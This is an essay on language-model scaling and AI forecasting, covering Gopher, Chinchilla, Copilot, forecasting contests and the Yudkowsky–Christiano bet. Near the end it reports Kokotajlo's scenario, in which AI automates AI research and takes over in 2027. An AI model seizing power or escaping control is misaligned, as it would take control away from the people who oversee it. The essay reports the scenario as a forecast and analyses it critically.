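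The most striking result was on the RACE-h reading exams, which offer four answers to each question. The models in the Gopher family with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27%, 26% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gopher itself scored 71.6%. Megatron-Turing NLG, with nearly twice Gopher's parameters, had scored 47.9%. Size explains the difference within the Gopher family, since those models were trained on the same text. It can't explain Gopher's lead over a larger model, so DeepMind's choice of text or some other difference in method must have mattered too.

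Rae and colleagues wrote that on some tasks scale seems to "unlock" an ability. Their model family is poorly suited to testing that idea because Gopher is 40 times the size of the next largest model. Scores might have risen steadily across that range or jumped at one point within it. Multiple-choice scoring can also make steady progress look abrupt, because a model gets no credit for assigning more probability to the right answer until that answer becomes more probable than every wrong one.

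Gopher also showed that larger models do not always answer less truthfully, despite worrying earlier results. TruthfulQA tests models with questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In several earlier model families, including GPT-3's, larger models had done worse on it, apparently because they reproduced human errors more faithfully. In the Gopher family, scores rose between 1.4 billion and 280 billion parameters, and Gopher was the first model to do clearly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version.

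Without a prompt, the models produced little toxic (rude or disrespectful) text, regardless of size. Given a toxic opening, larger models continued in kind more often than smaller ones, though the effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic comments, while the smallest did no better than chance. As with Codex and buggy code, larger models matched their context more closely, which can be good or bad depending on the context.

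### Why larger models might disappoint

Two weeks before DeepMind published Gopher, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2021), an experienced user of language models, argued against expecting too much from size in *larger language models may disappoint you*. The essay accepts that loss will keep falling and that a model with a low enough loss would need a large fraction of all human abilities. It disputes only the claim that models become more intelligent fast enough for feasible increases in size to matter. Gwern's evidence for that claim was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2.

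nostalgebraist thought researchers had not measured this properly. A score from a prompt mixes two abilities, working out which task the writer has in mind and doing the task. Larger models improve at both, so a higher score may partly reflect better guessing. When another writer, janus, looked into GPT-3's poor translations from French without examples, the model had often not attempted a translation at all. The examples in a longer prompt told a competent translator that someone wanted a translation.

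A prompt can also fail to bring out what a model can do. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out, or its extra size had added very little ability. The Codex misalignment test shows the problem clearly, because the same network scored differently on the same tasks depending on the quality of the code that came before them.

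nostalgebraist expected abilities to grow gradually. The training penalises a model most for its worst predictions, so extra capacity goes first to whatever the model does worst, and every skill improves a little at a time. Years of running a chatbot on successively larger models had left the same impression. The larger ones wrote sensibly for longer, but when they failed, they failed as absurdly as before. nostalgebraist predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and that little would come of their abstract reasoning.

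By the time the essay appeared, its author no longer endorsed all of it. Notes added in November mention a training method that had already let researchers measure GPT-style models more fairly, and early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tests. On two of four example tasks, performance improved smoothly with model size, and on the other two it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

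Codex fits the gradual picture well, gaining about three points per doubling. Gopher's reading score is harder to fit, though a sceptic could say that the smaller models had failed to follow the exam's format. For mathematics and logic, DeepMind's results in 2021 were close to what nostalgebraist expected. The forecast about reasoning has since failed. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that advances in reasoning and mathematics have accompanied further falls in loss. Training methods contributed as well as size. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after their initial training on text, yet scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training program rewards success. This is consistent with Rae and colleagues' narrower conclusion that scale *alone*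 would not be enough.

### Chinchilla

DeepMind trained every model in the Gopher family on the same 300 billion tokens, which is about 42 tokens per parameter for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and about one for Gopher itself. Comparing the models therefore could not show DeepMind whether more text would have helped more than more parameters, a limitation that few people noticed in 2021.

In March 2022 another DeepMind team published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), for which it had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The team found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about three times larger and use about three times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised making it five times larger with only twice the text.

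Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to a network during training. Developers lower it as a run proceeds, and the loss is best when the decrease finishes at the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to, so the best amount of text seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

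To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Approximate compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
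| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla scored 82.3% on RACE-h, nearly 11 points above Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5% to Gopher's 60%. It also needed only about a quarter as much computation as Gopher to generate each token.

Chinchilla's results undermined much of the argument about parameter counts. It was the smallest of the four models but performed best, beating even Megatron-Turing NLG, which was the largest and had used the most compute. The LessWrong readers who saw a slowdown because models had stopped growing a hundredfold were judging progress by parameter count, which developers had been setting too high.

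Gwern's old worry about running out of text also looked more pressing. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG needs 10.6 trillion tokens, more than four times what DeepMind had collected and about 39 times what Microsoft and Nvidia had used.

Chinchilla showed that developers had been getting less from their compute than they could, so scaling could do more than the models of 2021 suggested. But its improvement over Gopher came from a better understanding of training, with almost no extra compute, so a forecast based only on hardware and budgets would have missed it.

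### Compute and algorithms in 2026

By 2026 it had become harder for outsiders to separate the effects of size, data and method. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had released for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Those models are successive products that were not all trained the same way, so the curve alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

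Jared Kaplan, who co-authored both the 2020 scaling law paper and the Codex paper, was chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic by December 2026. That month, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 200 times Gopher's total, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). backslashN found this alarming because many proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large concentrations of computing power.

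Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true if researchers need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even when the final training run is fairly small.

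## GitHub Copilot and the forecasts made in 2021

HumanEval measures which problems Codex can solve, but not how much more work a programmer gets done with it. GitHub began to find out in June 2021, when it released a preview of Copilot, which uses a version of Codex to suggest the next line or a whole function as a programmer types. One early user on LessWrong needed a function to find where two lines cross, and would normally have copied one from a website. Copilot wrote the function, and it passed the user's tests.

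About 40% of the programs Copilot wrote in security-sensitive scenarios were vulnerable to attack, according to an August 2021 study that a reader of Michaël Trazzi's *The Codex Skeptic FAQ* (2021) pointed to. The figure covers situations where mistakes matter most, not everyday code. It still means that someone has to check Copilot's work, which uses up some of the time saved.

### The argument from code to timelines

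Trazzi, who had early access to the tools, was writing for programmers who thought Codex would not affect their jobs. He also argued that Codex could speed up AI progress, because the people who build language models are programmers too. If Codex saves them a little time, they finish a better version sooner, and that version saves them more time. Trazzi thought any forecast of AI progress should include this feedback loop, while conceding that talented engineers were not yet coding much faster.

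One reader doubted that faster coding would improve Copilot much, arguing that better training data probably mattered more. Trazzi replied that engineers also write code to collect and clean data, and that GitHub could learn from the suggestions users accept.

Another reader objected that many things make programmers more productive, including drugs that sharpen thinking, and it would be odd to say that all of them bring full automation closer. This reader agreed that enormous productivity gains from Codex would be a sign that full automation was near, mainly because such gains would be evidence that OpenAI could improve Codex until it did the whole job, and only slightly because OpenAI's own staff would work faster.

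Simple arithmetic supports the objection, at least for small gains. If a tool makes researchers 5% faster, an advance that was ten years away arrives about six months early. The loop matters much more once the gains are large, and by then the tools will be obviously powerful.

Gwern expected only modest gains in ordinary programming, citing Amdahl's law, under which the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the total gain. If AI did half of a programmer's work instantly, the programmer would be only twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require AI to do at least 90% of the work. Professional programmers spend most of their time reviewing, maintaining and debugging large existing systems, where code that is 99% right may not be good enough.

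Gwern thought a model too unreliable to fix bugs in a company's software might still be good at proposing changes to a learning algorithm, which researchers could then test. A few hundred lines of code can define and train a neural network, because the complexity ends up in the learned parameters, and several past breakthroughs changed only a few lines. Since an algorithm that is almost right can be useless, the last small fix might produce a breakthrough without warning.

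This argument is alarming, but even a short change can be very hard to find. Researchers may need many expensive training runs to learn which line to change.

So far the order has been the reverse of the one Gwern feared. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes AI systems that write code and increasingly write the tests and check the results too. His *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites measurements by METR, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. In 2022, GPT-3.5 could complete 30-second tasks about half the time. The task length at that success rate rose to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. Progress has been very fast, but people have had years of warning.

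AI systems have had more trouble inventing learning algorithms. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI systems' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result covers a single invention, but it tests Gwern's idea quite directly and counts against it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from case studies of two unpublished research projects. Agents did all the engineering for both, but the original researchers rejected the results.

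*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It gave models eight open-ended research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide (an advantage of between 1.15 and 4.37 times). This advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but the models' final scores showed no similar acceleration.

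Choosing good experiments on a given problem may be easier than inventing a new method. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Trazzi's loop now looks real, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its strength.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Trazzi and Gwern gave few numbers that anyone could check later. To get some, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes to professional forecasters in August 2021 for predicting the best scores on four AI tests at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, was then 6.9%.

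| June | Forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | over 97%, on a subset of 500 problems |

On MMLU, the exams in 57 subjects, the forecasters expected a top score of 57.1% by June 2022. Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, and the best score by the deadline was 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results were both far higher than expected, and that the forecasters had given such high scores very little probability.

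The forecasters were unlucky that the 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day their forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. A single deadline is therefore weak evidence of how good a forecast was, but the 2023 result shows that the forecasters also badly misjudged the trend.

Experts probably did no better. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected as much as 52% by 2025. His group, which created the MATH test, had extrapolated from the models of the time and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, more than twenty orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. The group had added, correctly, that progress would probably need better algorithms. Google trained Minerva, which set the 50.3% record, on a large amount of mathematical text, and the model wrote out its reasoning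 step by step. The extrapolation from model size failed because researchers changed the method.

Some of the error came from the contest's website, which limited how uncertain a forecaster could be. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast without that limit. This forecast was for 2026, four years later, and 50.3% was still around its 75th percentile.

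Forecasters overestimated progress on a third test in the contest, which measures whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. This is bad news for safety, since abilities were growing faster than robustness. Open Philanthropy also notes a July 2021 review of 64 earlier AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

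Forecasters also seem able to learn. Steinhardt made new predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the next year's MATH and MMLU results fell well within the predicted ranges. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%.

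### Kokotajlo's scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, attempted a more ambitious forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022 as realistic as he could make it, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account.

| Year in the scenario | Prediction | Outcome |
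|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Companies turn large models into chatbots, and hype and investment soar | Largely right; OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda becomes a major problem | No such rise by spring 2025 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Right, but in late 2022 |
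| 2025 | Developers focus on running models for longer before they answer, not on making them bigger | Largely right, and early; OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in 2024 |
| 2026 | Assistants do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Largely right |

The verdicts on chips, propaganda and Diplomacy come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in which the writer Scott Alexander said Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing the exceptions. Alexander had by then joined Kokotajlo's new organisation, the AI Futures Project, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, the correct predictions are impressive for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. For comparison, Gwern predicted in mid-2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their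 models directly, and later called this the most important wrong prediction in the piece.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But Kokotajlo had predicted useful assistants, not replacements for staff. METR's 12-hour tasks are also well beyond what anyone could do with GPT-3.

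Kokotajlo's longer-term forecasts in 2021 had a median date of around 2029, and an unfinished continuation of the story had AI taking over in 2027. He later complained that readers who expected powerful AI to be 20 or more years away had found the scenario plausible without noticing where it was heading. He thought that by 2026 in the story, AI already had early forms of the abilities it would need to speed up AI research and take over.

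He has a point, since a person who accepts the first five years should explain why the sixth wouldn't follow. But the correct predictions are mostly about products, investment and the direction of research. They are weaker evidence about whether AI will automate AI research, and almost no evidence about whether it would then seize power. There is also a selection effect. People still discuss this scenario partly because it did well, and a similar one that failed would be easier to forget.

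### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano continued their argument about gradual and sudden progress in November 2021, and struggled to find anything to bet on. Gwern described the difficulty in a related discussion, saying that nobody could tell from the loss curve when a model would be able to hack computers. Yudkowsky agreed, and doubted that predicting gradual progress meant much if only the curve was gradual. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict revenue, jobs or scores on any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if those were the wrong ones.

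Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years.

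In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access, and OpenAI had not built it specifically for the Olympiad. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

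Yudkowsky's victory is modest evidence in his favour. He had given the event twice the probability Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky two to one, if this were the only evidence. If no AI had won, the same observer would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable to update less.

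The bet also had little to do with their main disagreement, which was about crowded and well-funded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. He did say in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, noting that four contests gave AI four chances at an unusually easy set of problems. His low odds on the hardest problem look more accurate than his odds on gold.

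### RETRO and clever innovations

Another test of Christiano's view came within weeks of the dialogue. He had said that within a few years it would surprise him if a single clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. In December 2021 DeepMind published RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 2 trillion tokens for text similar to the passage it is processing and uses what it finds to help predict the next token. This means it needs to store fewer facts in its parameters. RETRO roughly matched GPT-3 on a standard collection of text with one twenty-fifth as many parameters, and DeepMind said it took less than a tenth of the training compute.

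LessWrong readers asked Christiano whether this was the clear refutation it appeared to be. He was not surprised by the result. He pointed out that a person with a search engine is also much better at guessing the next word of a web page, and that users of a language model usually supply the relevant information anyway. He therefore expected a much smaller improvement on practical tasks than in loss. Another reader noticed that the database contained near-copies of some test passages, which RETRO could copy. The improvement looked fairly modest where there was little such overlap.

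Christiano's defence is sound as far as RETRO goes, and his claim was about later years in any case. One reader raised a harder example for him, a recent result in mathematics where adding a second model to check candidate answers helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger. Another reader expected many improvements worth a thousandfold increase in model size on olympiad-level problems. Christiano replied that an advantage of any given size gets harder to find as more people work on a problem. He also doubted that progress on the Olympiad would be so fast even while few people were working on it. Six months later, Minerva raised the score on MATH from 7% to 50%, which is some evidence against his doubt, though MATH is easier than the Olympiad. That result doesn't test his claim about fields where many people work. Testing it would require looking for a jump of that size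 where companies were already spending heavily.

### Timelines since 2021

Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, two years after the biological anchors report. Her median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. One reason, similar to Trazzi's argument, was that she now thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since other capabilities would soon follow. She also thought developers might be able to train such a system mostly on short tasks, which in her model requires far less compute. Finally, she had seen deep learning continue to improve with scale, sometimes surprisingly fast, with no major counterexample.

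By November 2026 some timelines were much shorter still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the participating forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, the loop Trazzi had described when Copilot was a few months old.

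The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Cotra's 2040 date had been a move towards shorter timelines in 2022, but four years later a similar date was the more cautious position in the debate.
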